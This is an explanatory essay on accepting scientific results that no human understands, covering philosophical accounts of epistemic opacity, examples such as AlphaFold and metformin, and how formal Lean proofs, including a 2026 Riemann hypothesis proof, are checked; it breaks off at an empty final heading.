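# Accepting and using scientific results that no human understands

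## What it means to have a result that nobody understands

A scientific result can be correct, and scientists can have good reason to rely on it, even though nobody can say why it holds. Doctors have long used such results. Machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, has made them common in other fields too. Programs now produce predictions, designs and mathematical proofs that specialists can check but cannot explain.

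An *opaque result* is a prediction, design or proof that no human can currently explain. It is also a *verified result* if it has passed the checks that the relevant scientific community accepts. An *understood result* is a verified result that members of that community can also explain, defend and contest. Most of the difficulty comes from results that are verified but still opaque, and three of them will serve as recurring examples.

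AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its developers trained it on more than 150,000 proteins whose structures were already known from experiments, according to Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist*. Its predictions are very accurate, but The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that they come with no explanatory model that a person could understand and reason from.

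In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, admits in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that he does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments.

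The third case, the diabetes drug metformin, is much older and involves no computer. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, but the computational biologist Matthew Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that nobody fully understands how it works.

### Predicting, explaining and understanding

To predict is to state in advance what someone will observe. An explanation is an account of why it happens, and it can exist in a textbook that no living person has read. Understanding is a person's own grasp of why something holds. Others can test for it, because someone who understands a thing can explain it, answer questions about what would happen under different circumstances, and apply it to a case that is new to them.

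*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) lists prediction, explanation, manipulation and understanding as separate aims of science, and notes that a model may achieve one without the others. Geologists can explain earthquakes but cannot predict the day of the next one. An idealised model may also make no accurate predictions and still help a person see which causes matter.

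For most of the history of science, few people noticed that prediction and explanation could be separated, because the two tended to arrive together. The Transmitter gives the example of the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to describe the electrical spike of a nerve cell. With only four variables, the equations predicted the shape of the spike and also explained it by a fast flow of sodium into the cell and a slower flow of potassium out. The theory compresses a large body of observations into a description short enough for a person to run through in their head.

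An experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, which The Transmitter also describes, shows accurate prediction without compression. The researchers simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, on them. It predicted future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational forces behind the motion, but the forces it produced were nonsense, and they implied different laws of gravitation for different subsets of the data. The experiment tested one network on simulated data, with one method for extracting a law, so larger networks or other methods might succeed. But it shows that near-perfect predictions of planets' positions are weak evidence that a model contains anything like the law of gravitation.

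Understanding also differs from knowledge. A person can know *that* something is so, and even *why* it is so, on somebody else's word. Philosophers use the term *understanding-why* for the kind of understanding that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates with the sentence "I understand why the house burnt down". In a 2009 example from Duncan Pritchard, faulty wiring burns down a family's house, and the father, who knows something about wiring, tells his young son the cause. The boy now knows why the house burned down, because he has a true answer from a reliable source, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. He has no basis for judging whether the fire would have happened with the electricity switched off, or whether the neighbours should have their own wiring inspected.

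One might reply that the father just knows more, for example that current heats a wire and that old insulation cracks. On that view, understanding is more knowledge, not something different in kind. Opponents point out that understanding comes in degrees, while knowledge as philosophers usually conceive it does not, and that two people can share the same piece of knowledge while one of them understands far more. The dispute can stay open here, because on either view the boy lacks something his father has.

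The boy's situation is called *epistemic dependence*, which means he accepts a claim because of reasons that someone else has and he does not. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues in other specialities in this way, and nobody thinks the worse of them for it. An opaque result is peculiar because it has no equivalent of the boy's father, who understands the claim. For now, nobody understands the 17 million lines of Lean. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

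People who trust the proof need not be trusting it blindly. They may understand in detail how Lean's checker works and why it would reject a false step, just as a physician may understand exactly why a clinical trial is good evidence that metformin lowers blood sugar. A community can have many good reasons to believe a result and still have almost no explanation of why it holds.

### What a trained network is

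Many opaque results come from neural networks, which are very long formulas with adjustable numbers in them. A network consists of many small units arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from the layer before, computes the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The result goes to the next layer. The weights w and the constants b are the network's *parameters*, which start out more or less random. A training program then feeds in an example with a known answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error, and shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody picks the final values or writes down a rule about proteins or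 planets.

Anyone who has the network's file can print out every parameter and, with unlimited patience, recompute any output by hand. They would still be unable to explain why calculations like these lead to the right answer. A single weight means nothing on its own, because its effect on the output depends on the other weights, and no line of the printout corresponds to a statement such as "the chain bends here because these two regions repel water". The physicist Steven Weinberg made the same point about a glass of water in 1987. If a computer could follow every molecule in the glass, he wrote, all one would have is "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature.

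### Humphreys's definition of opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) quotes the Weinberg passage. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, had used the term *epistemic opacity* in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He sharpened it in the 2009 paper, a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. By his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if and only if X does not know all the elements of it that are epistemically relevant.

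A process, meaning the route from input to output, can be opaque even when its output is as plain as a single number. An opaque process therefore differs from an opaque result, although the two often go together. The trials that established metformin's benefit are open to inspection from beginning to end, but how the drug works inside the patient's body remains obscure.

Opacity is relative to a person. A brain scanner is opaque to most of the doctors who read its images and much less so to the engineers who designed it. Opacity is also relative to a time, so it can end. Frigg and Reiss had suggested that new mathematics might one day solve the equations that only computers can handle now, and that this would change nothing philosophically important. Humphreys replies that it would, because exact solutions would remove the opacity of the step from model to application.

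The phrase "does not know *all*" makes a process opaque to anyone who is ignorant of even one relevant element. By this standard, nearly every scientist who has used a purchased instrument has worked with an opaque process. Humphreys mentions that one could define partial and full opacity, but he does not define them.

The definition depends mostly on what counts as *epistemically relevant*. The relevant elements are those that bear on whether the output is justified, and Humphreys says only that they will depend on the kind of process. People can disagree about which elements these are, as when one mathematician regards a step as part of a theorem's justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether the user of an instrument needs to know how it works inside to know that its display is accurate. The choice is starker still with neural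 networks, because someone who counts the individual weights as the relevant elements will look for something quite different from someone who counts the patterns that the weights jointly encode. This ambiguity is one reason later writers distinguish several kinds of opacity.

Humphreys adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He grants that large collaborations are similar, since no single member understands the whole, but says their opacity has a very different source. In a collaboration, people have thought through each part of the work.

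The idea of opacity here shifts somewhat between what humans by nature cannot follow and what would merely take them too long. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, defines it more practically, as the inability of the person responsible for a decision to survey the steps in time. One could model this as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of inspecting how it was produced. If that is right, much opacity could be reduced with enough effort, and a community can ask whether that effort is worthwhile. Schliesser also denies that opacity is special to AI. Other people's minds are opaque in this sense, as is much of what happens in one's own brain. Physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a calculation many times with random numbers, even where nobody could follow them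 in practice.

Humphreys argues more broadly that computational methods "push humans away from the centre" of science. Locke, Berkeley and Hume wrote about *human* knowledge, as the titles of their books show, and twentieth-century philosophy of science mostly continued to treat science as something humans do and understand. Humphreys writes that a growing number of fields now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and that people have to work out how to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He calls this the *anthropocentric predicament*.

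Humphreys distinguishes two scenarios. In the *hybrid scenario*, machines carry out part of the science and humans deal with the results, so models and notations have to suit both. In the *automated scenario*, machines do all of the science, and human cognitive limits no longer matter. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but expected the hybrid one to last for the near term. Alpöge's account of his six weeks with Claude still fits the hybrid scenario, but barely. He steered the search in certain directions while the model proposed and developed arguments, and by the last stages, he says, it had far surpassed him.

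### How new the situation is

Evans and Duede (2025) write in *After science* that curiosity once led people to try to understand nature, and control over nature often followed. They describe this order as now inverted, with the ability to control "beginning to outpace human understanding" and, in some instances, seemingly possible with no understanding at all. They fear that this could weaken curiosity and so lead to fewer new questions.

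Metformin shows that control without understanding is not new, so the claim has to be about how fast such results arrive. Recent mathematics supports that claim, at least by analogy. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has helped to solve since September 2026, and describes academics scrambling to work out how. Their effort is some evidence against the fear that people will lose their curiosity. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* expects mathematicians to spend months studying the Riemann proof for insight, even though almost none of them had doubted the conclusion. Nobody has evidence yet on whether that interest would survive a thousand such proofs a year.

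Carter worries that knowledge from AI systems could become incompatible with human understanding, either because its concepts do not map onto human ones or because its form suits other AI systems better than human investigators. He calls this risk the *legibility problem* and distinguishes it from the problem of seeing inside a network, since a community could have perfect access to a system's inner workings and still be unable to make sense of its findings. His model is chess, where the best engines play moves that grandmasters trust but cannot fully explain. For a while, a human and an engine together could beat either alone. Carter says that a human partner added nothing after DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself the game in under four hours in 2017.

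The analogy with chess is weaker than it looks, as Carter partly acknowledges. Chess has fixed rules, and a win counts whether or not anyone understands it. A scientific finding has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it is useful, so he thinks discoveries nobody understands may go unused in a mass of output that no institution can interpret. It is also unclear whether machine findings will be based on unfamiliar concepts. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that when researchers analysed an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas that people had experimented with but never managed to combine. His first impression of the full Riemann proof, however, was that it worked quite differently.

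History also gives some reason for calm, because scientists have changed their standards of intelligibility before. Huygens and Leibniz objected that Newton's gravity, a force acting across empty space, explained nothing, since on the accepted view bodies moved one another only by contact. Physicists used Newton's law anyway, and within a few generations it had become their model of what an explanation should be. Quantum mechanics forced a similar adjustment. On a smaller scale, Ting and colleagues recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed those who relied on simulations as not doing "real" theory, an attitude that has since shifted. If the standard changes, a result that nobody finds intelligible today might seem ordinary to people who grow up working with it.

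That precedent is a fairly good answer to Carter's fear of alien concepts, but a poor one to the problem of sheer size. Newton's law was strange, but it fits on one line, and a student can learn to reason with it in an afternoon. The Transmitter notes that it barely improved on the predictions of the old Earth-centred astronomy. Its advantage was brevity, since one law covered orbits, tides and falling apples. People can get used to a strange idea by using it, but it's much less clear that they could get used to 17 million lines of code or a file of many millions of weights.

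### What a community has to decide

Researchers who receive a result that nobody understands must first establish what they don't understand, because their later decisions depend on it. Finding out how a program reached an answer takes different work from finding out why the answer is true. They must then check the result. If it is a proof too long to read, they need to decide which programs to rely on and work out what those programs leave unchecked. To check a predictive model that gives no reasons, they need to choose test cases, including some unlike those in its training data.

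After checking a result, scientists have to decide how much to believe it. They may *accept* a claim, meaning they commit to working with it, without believing that it is true. They also need to know whose word they are taking. Then they must decide whether to use the result while nobody understands it, as physicians did with metformin, and how much effort to put into finding out why it holds.

The remaining decisions concern the field as a whole. A field has *explanatory control* when it can explain why its results hold, find and correct their errors, and choose what to ask next. It could lose that ability gradually, through many individually sensible decisions to use what works, so someone has to watch for signs of the loss. The field also has to decide how much understanding to require for which results, and who may enforce that requirement when a working answer is already available.

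## Finding out what exactly is not understood

A computer-aided proof too long to read, a structure predicted by AlphaFold and the effect of metformin on blood sugar can all be opaque, but for very different reasons. A mathematician with enough time and patience could read the whole proof, but reading everything ever published about metformin would not tell a pharmacologist how it works, because nobody has found out. Researchers who receive an opaque result should first establish what kind of gap they face, because different gaps need different work.

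### Five kinds of gap

Some arguments are too long to survey. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) considers computer-aided proofs in which a program works through thousands of cases. Checking a printout of every case line by line could take more than a human lifetime. Even someone who finished might not see how the steps together produce the result. A shorter proof would help, as would an outline that groups the steps under a few main ideas.

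Even a small trained network can work in ways that people don't understand. Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that people could in principle inspect every unit of a rather small network, and it would still be unclear at first what each unit contributes to the prediction. Making the network smaller is therefore not enough, and researchers need ways to find out what its parts do.

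People can also understand a model perfectly without knowing whether it matches the world. An economist may write a simple simulation of a housing market and know every rule in it, but have no evidence that real buyers follow those rules. She needs evidence about buyers, which further study of the simulation won't provide.

In other cases, such as metformin and protein folding, the phenomenon itself has no known mechanism. Boge notes that AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of the program, led to more than 200 million predicted structures, compared with roughly 300,000 known from experiments, but left open why a protein folds as it does. Even a complete account of how the network works might not answer that question, so biologists might still have to study folding itself. The network could be predicting the final shape from regularities among known proteins, without representing the physical steps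 by which a chain folds.

Finally, an output may depend on concepts that people don't have. This possibility underlies Carter's legibility problem. Creel observes that the factors behind a machine's classification differ in kind from the reasons humans would give, so access to them may explain little. It is hard to know how often this happens in science. When a concept is missing, someone has to form it, name it and learn to reason with it.

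A single result can have several of these gaps. The inner workings of AlphaFold's network are poorly understood, and so is the mechanism by which proteins fold into the structures it predicts.

### Which part is opaque, and to whom

Creel draws finer distinctions for cases where the obstacle to understanding is a computer program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

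Climate models can lose functional transparency as they grow. Modellers join submodels of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and add local fixes, or kludges, that make the whole model run but have no theoretical justification. After enough fixes, the program may no longer quite follow the algorithm it appears to implement. A lack of structural transparency can hide coding errors. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found some by computing the same function with two standard software packages and comparing the results. Other cosmologists had been using the packages without knowing about the errors. Problems can also arise when the algorithm and the code are both correct. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover that by reading the program.

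Neural networks don't fit this scheme perfectly. Their developers know the training algorithm but not the rule it produces, so Creel concludes that the networks lack functional transparency.

Creel also describes how researchers at Google had an image-recognition network generate pictures of what it classified as dumbbells. The pictures also contained forearms and biceps. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training data had an arm holding it. Creel counts learning this about the data as run transparency, and the researchers could correct the problem without knowing how the network computed its answers. They assumed that the arms were an error, but Creel points out that one could also regard being lifted as part of what a dumbbell is for. When a machine's categories differ from human ones, it isn't always obvious whether the difference is a mistake or an unfamiliar concept.

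Creel's distinctions only apply to computation, so they don't help with metformin. Boge and his colleague Paul Grünke propose a more general classification based on whether anyone could remove the opacity. They keep Humphreys's opaque and *essentially* opaque processes and add *fundamentally* opaque ones, whose relevant elements no one at all can fully know. It makes sense to study a process that is merely opaque and to look for a way around one that is fundamentally opaque. Scientists will often struggle to tell which they have, since something nobody has worked out can easily look unknowable.

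Boge and Grünke also ask whether the opacity comes from sheer complexity or from the method itself. They conclude that AI does not make opacity deeper, because all three levels can occur without it. Even the manufacturer of a measuring instrument knows its detailed behavior only up to a point, and the uncertainty usually grows when components from several manufacturers work together.

Some opacity affects only certain users. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, call this kind perspectival and cite Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity: complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Secrecy and illiteracy can be addressed through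 disclosure and teaching, without a scientific discovery. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that "opacity" can describe either a property of an AI system or the situation of the people using it. Before anyone declares that nobody understands a result, it is worth checking whether the specialists who built the method do.

### Sullivan's argument about the link

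Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity by itself does not stop a model from providing understanding. In her view, the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the intuitive view that scientists can learn why something happens from a model only if they understand the model, and names Sullivan as its leading challenger.

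Her first example is fully transparent. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could make a city racially segregated. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. He repeated this until no coin had to move. By then the board was segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours were of its own type.

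Anyone can understand this model in a few minutes, but it shows only how segregation could come about, which philosophers call a *how-possibly explanation*. To explain why an actual city is segregated, researchers also need evidence that its residents have such preferences and that these preferences influence where they move. Schelling had no such evidence, and tests in the early 1990s provided only limited evidence. Researchers don't need to know which programming language a computer version uses or where a particular coin moved. Sullivan concludes that evidence about the link between the model and real cities increased people's understanding of segregation, and that more detail about the implementation would have added nothing.

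She then compares three deep neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link is strong, and the network can help them explain to a patient why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not distinguish those who would develop it. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan says that Deep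 Patient shows how prediction from records is possible and suggests correlations to investigate, but does not yet explain why people fall ill.

In the remaining case, researchers trained a network to infer sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay person from a straight one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory. Despite its accuracy, the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

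The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't. Sullivan keeps opacity the same across the three networks, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if one became less opaque. The mole network also builds on decades of dermatology, and much of the understanding in that example would exist without the network. If the network picked up a warning sign that no dermatologist had noticed, doctors would have to find out what the sign was before they could explain it.

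Sullivan's own conditions allow for some of this. She accepts that a model cannot provide understanding if it is a black box "at the highest level", meaning that people know only its inputs and outputs. She thinks deep networks are not black boxes in this sense, because their developers know how they trained and validated them and can check roughly which parts of an image affect the output. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she adds that when errors would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger evidence for the link and more transparency about the model. So she thinks that understanding from a model requires some transparency, but not full transparency.

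### Boge's objection

Boge thinks Sullivan's account is incomplete because deep learning adds a kind of opacity that complex simulations do not have. People may not know how a simulation works in detail or what happened in a particular run, but with a trained network they may also not know *what* it has learned from the data.

His example is a 2018 experiment by the physicists Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek. They had a network sort data from particle collisions by whether they came from known or new particles. Physicists do this by inferring quantities such as the masses of short-lived particles that appear partway through a decay. When the researchers statistically removed that information from the data, the network failed at the task. This indicates that it had been relying on the same quantities without being told to.

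The experiment is a good way to find out what a network has learned, but it only works if someone has a candidate quantity in mind. Physicists already had the concept of mass and knew how to remove the relevant information. If a network relied on a quantity nobody had thought of, they would not know what to remove. Boge's kind of opacity can therefore turn into the problem of missing concepts, which is most serious where a network might discover something new.

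Boge and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to. Researchers can't collect evidence that Deep Patient's predictions reflect the causes of disease until they have some idea whether it is responding to symptoms or to doctors' habits, so finding out what it has learned is part of establishing the link. In a later restatement, Sullivan says that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on rather than the inner details of how it works, and these features are close to what Boge says is unknown. Boge is right that this gap deserves separate attention, but Sullivan is also right that scientists who knew what a network had learned would still need evidence that those features matter in the world.

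### Black holes and borrowed opacity

Astronomers who make images of black holes already rely on simulations that they don't fully understand, and they are now considering using machine learning. The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder ask what new problems machine learning would create.

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to resolve as much detail as a single dish the size of the Earth. In 2019 its team released the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87, and in 2022 an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The telescopes collect so little of the signal that many very different images fit the data, so the imaging algorithms have to fill the gaps with general assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. Machine learning is attractive mainly because it is fast. The existing analysis is slow, as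 both images used observations from 2017, and planned extensions of the array would produce far more data.

The team made these images without relying on physical simulations of black holes, but it needs simulations to interpret them, for example to estimate a black hole's mass. The standard simulations calculate how hot plasma behaves in a very strong gravitational field. For Sagittarius A*, the team compared them with eleven observational constraints, including the size of the source and how much it varies over time. None of the standard simulations satisfied all eleven, though two satisfied the nine that don't concern variability. Six exploratory simulations satisfied every constraint at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran it for longer.

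Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because the scientists cannot tell which features of the simulations are responsible for the failures. Failing a test would not by itself make them opaque. The team thought the simulations were probably missing some physics, but it was also possible that someone had measured or applied a constraint incorrectly, or that the simulations predicted a constrained quantity badly for numerical reasons. Scientists wrote every equation in these programs without using machine learning, yet they can't trace a wrong output back to a wrong assumption.

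Doboszewski and Elder then examine three machine learning methods. R2D2 uses a series of deep networks to improve an image step by step. α-DPI uses a deep network to estimate features such as the diameter of the bright ring. Both are opaque, but slower methods can already do the same kind of work, so astronomers can compare the results. PRIMO, which has produced a sharper version of the M87 image, concerns Doboszewski and Elder most, although it is the easiest of the three to understand. It assembles an image from components learned from examples rather than using a deep network, and this technique is not generally considered opaque. However, its developers took the examples from 30,720 snapshots of the plasma simulations, so errors in the simulations can carry over into its images. This is less of a worry for M87, where a clear class of simulations fits the observations, than for Sagittarius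 A*.

Doboszewski and Elder do not rank machine learning and simulations by opacity. They conclude that the most troubling opacity in the field has little to do with the complexity of machine learning, and that astronomers can rely on an opaque method under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities. Researchers must keep track of biases that their choices introduce and test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. If they go beyond that domain, for example to higher resolution, the results should agree with those of independent methods. When these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method explainable.

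In a search for asteroid trails in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope, more than 11,000 volunteers identified 1,488 trails, and astronomers used their classifications to train a network. The network found 2,487 new trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because people could look at its findings and judge for themselves.

This is a convincing argument about reliability, but a reliable method need not give anyone understanding. One of the paper's own examples also shows how opacity can be a problem. Cosmologists trained a network on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and a network trained on the second set failed on the first. Differences between the simulations may be the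 cause, but this is hard to establish because nobody knows what the networks learned, which is the gap Boge describes. Astronomers may be able to use a network without understanding it while it keeps passing its tests, but once it fails one, they have a reason to find out what it learned.

For each kind of gap, the table below gives a question that can reveal it and a remedy to try. The questions are worth asking once it is clear that no specialist has the answer.

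| What people do not understand | Question that reveals it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| An argument too long to survey | Could a specialist follow any single step, but not the whole? | Look for a shorter argument, or write an outline that groups the steps under a few main ideas |
| The inner working of a model | Can anyone say what the model has learned and how its parts produce the output? | Study the trained model, and remove information from its inputs to see when it fails |
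| How the model connects to the phenomenon | If everyone understood the model completely, would they still doubt that the world works the same way? | Gather evidence from outside the model, such as trials, surveys or independent measurements |
| The mechanism of the phenomenon | Would the puzzle remain if the model had never existed? | Run experiments on the phenomenon itself |
| The concepts in the output | Do specialists run out of words when they try to describe what the model responds to? | Form a new concept, then test whether people can use it to reason about new cases |

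## Checking a proof too long to read

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. A journal sends the proof to referees, who look for steps that don't follow. Referees can't do this properly when the proof is too long to survey, a problem mathematicians faced long before anyone used AI to write proofs.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They reduced the problem to a large but finite number of cases and used computer programs to rule out each one. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the panel said it was "99% sure" that the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática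 es*.

The referees had found no serious error, but they could not check all of the computer calculations, and the figure did not come from any measurement. A mathematician who wanted to build on the theorem could not tell from their verdict where a mistake might be or do anything to reduce the doubt.

Hales decided that a machine would have to check the proof, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole argument in a formal language so that a program could check every step. The project took him and his collaborators until August 2014, nearly three times as long as the referees had spent. Such delays were common. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, had no formal verification until 2005. In both cases people translated an existing proof for a machine. Levent Alpöge released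 his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a formal language from the start, which is the main reason others could check it within a day.

### How a proof assistant works

Alpöge used Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Here is a complete Lean theorem in two lines:

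```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the *formal statement*. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q, and an assumption h that both are true (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The claim that q and p are both true comes after the last colon.

The second line is the *proof term*, a formula that builds a proof of the claim from the assumption. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair: first a proof of p, then a proof of q. So h.2 is the proof of q, h.1 is the proof of p, and the angle brackets join them in the new order.

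To check the theorem, Lean works out what the proof term proves and compares this with the claim. Here the term proves "q and p", so Lean accepts it. If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the term would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it, even though any human reader would ignore the difference. In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type, meaning a kind of object, and its proofs are the objects of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same operation as checking that a program returns the right kind of value.

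Hardly anyone writes long proofs this way. Authors mostly write short commands, called *tactics*, that tell Lean to simplify an expression or try a known theorem. A large part of the software, the *elaborator*, turns these commands into proof terms, and a much smaller part, the *kernel*, checks them. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can check whether the accounts balance without knowing anything about the business.

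It matters little who wrote a proof, because the kernel rejects any term that does not prove the statement, even though the elaborator may have bugs and a language model may have written the commands by trial and error. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, later proofs can use it by name, so even a very long proof is a large number of small ones that refer to each other.

### Five checks on a formal proof

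A claim that a proof has been verified in Lean still needs checking. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about such claims on his blog on 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement. According to Xataka, they are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. In practice there are five things to check, starting with the easiest.

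**The code compiles.** When Lean compiles a file, it builds the proof terms and passes them to the kernel. An error means some step failed. Successful compilation alone is weak evidence, because a file with large gaps can compile too.

**No step is left open.** Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof that the author intends to supply later. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces it with the theorem 2 = 2, which Lean accepts with a warning when `sorry` stands in for the proof. Lean would accept 2 = 3 with the same warning. The placeholder is useful for sketching a long argument, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a single `sorry` in a minor result lets Lean accept everything that depends on that result.

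**The proof assumes no extra axioms.** Mathlib rests on three axioms, statements it accepts without proof. One treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object. An author can declare more axioms, and could even declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so this trick is easy to catch. noze also warns about commands that hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, because users then have to trust much more software than the kernel.

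**Independent checkers accept the exported proof.** Lean's kernel has had bugs, so programmers have written other versions of it in different languages. Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. A Lean file can also run its own code while it compiles, so a malicious author might make a failed proof look successful. To prevent this, people checking the proof can export the proof terms as plain data, which runs no code, and give only that data to the other programs.

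According to Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee is that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture. Lean can compare two formal statements, but the original conjecture is in ordinary mathematical language, in Riemann's paper and in textbooks, so someone who understands both versions has to judge whether they match.

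### How a formal statement can go wrong

The zeta function assigns a complex number to nearly every complex number. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2. Suppose someone defines a function that equals 1 everywhere, names it "zeta", and proves that all its zeros have real part 1/2. The function has no zeros, so the theorem is true and takes one line to prove. The file compiles without gaps or extra axioms, and every independent checker accepts it, even though the theorem has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

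Similar mistakes do happen. In the Lean community's chat archive, someone who had written a file on the Riemann hypothesis admitted that the first version was more like a sketch, and that they had not fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on where a function applies. This mistake is easy to make because in Lean every function has a value everywhere, and 1/0 equals 0 by convention. A statement about 1/x therefore also covers x = 0 unless it excludes that case, which may make the statement false, or true for a trivial reason.

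A correct statement can also guarantee less than a hurried reader assumes. Slides by de Moura show a theorem about zlib, a widely used compression program, which an AI had rewritten in Lean. The theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, but a condition in the statement limits this to data smaller than about a gigabyte. The theorem also does not require the compressed data to be any smaller, so a program that copied its input unchanged into the right file format would satisfy it.

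A tool called comparator takes a short file containing only the intended statement and checks that the long proof proves exactly that statement, so people have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. Anthropic described comparator as the standard validation tool in an August 2026 post.

### The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis

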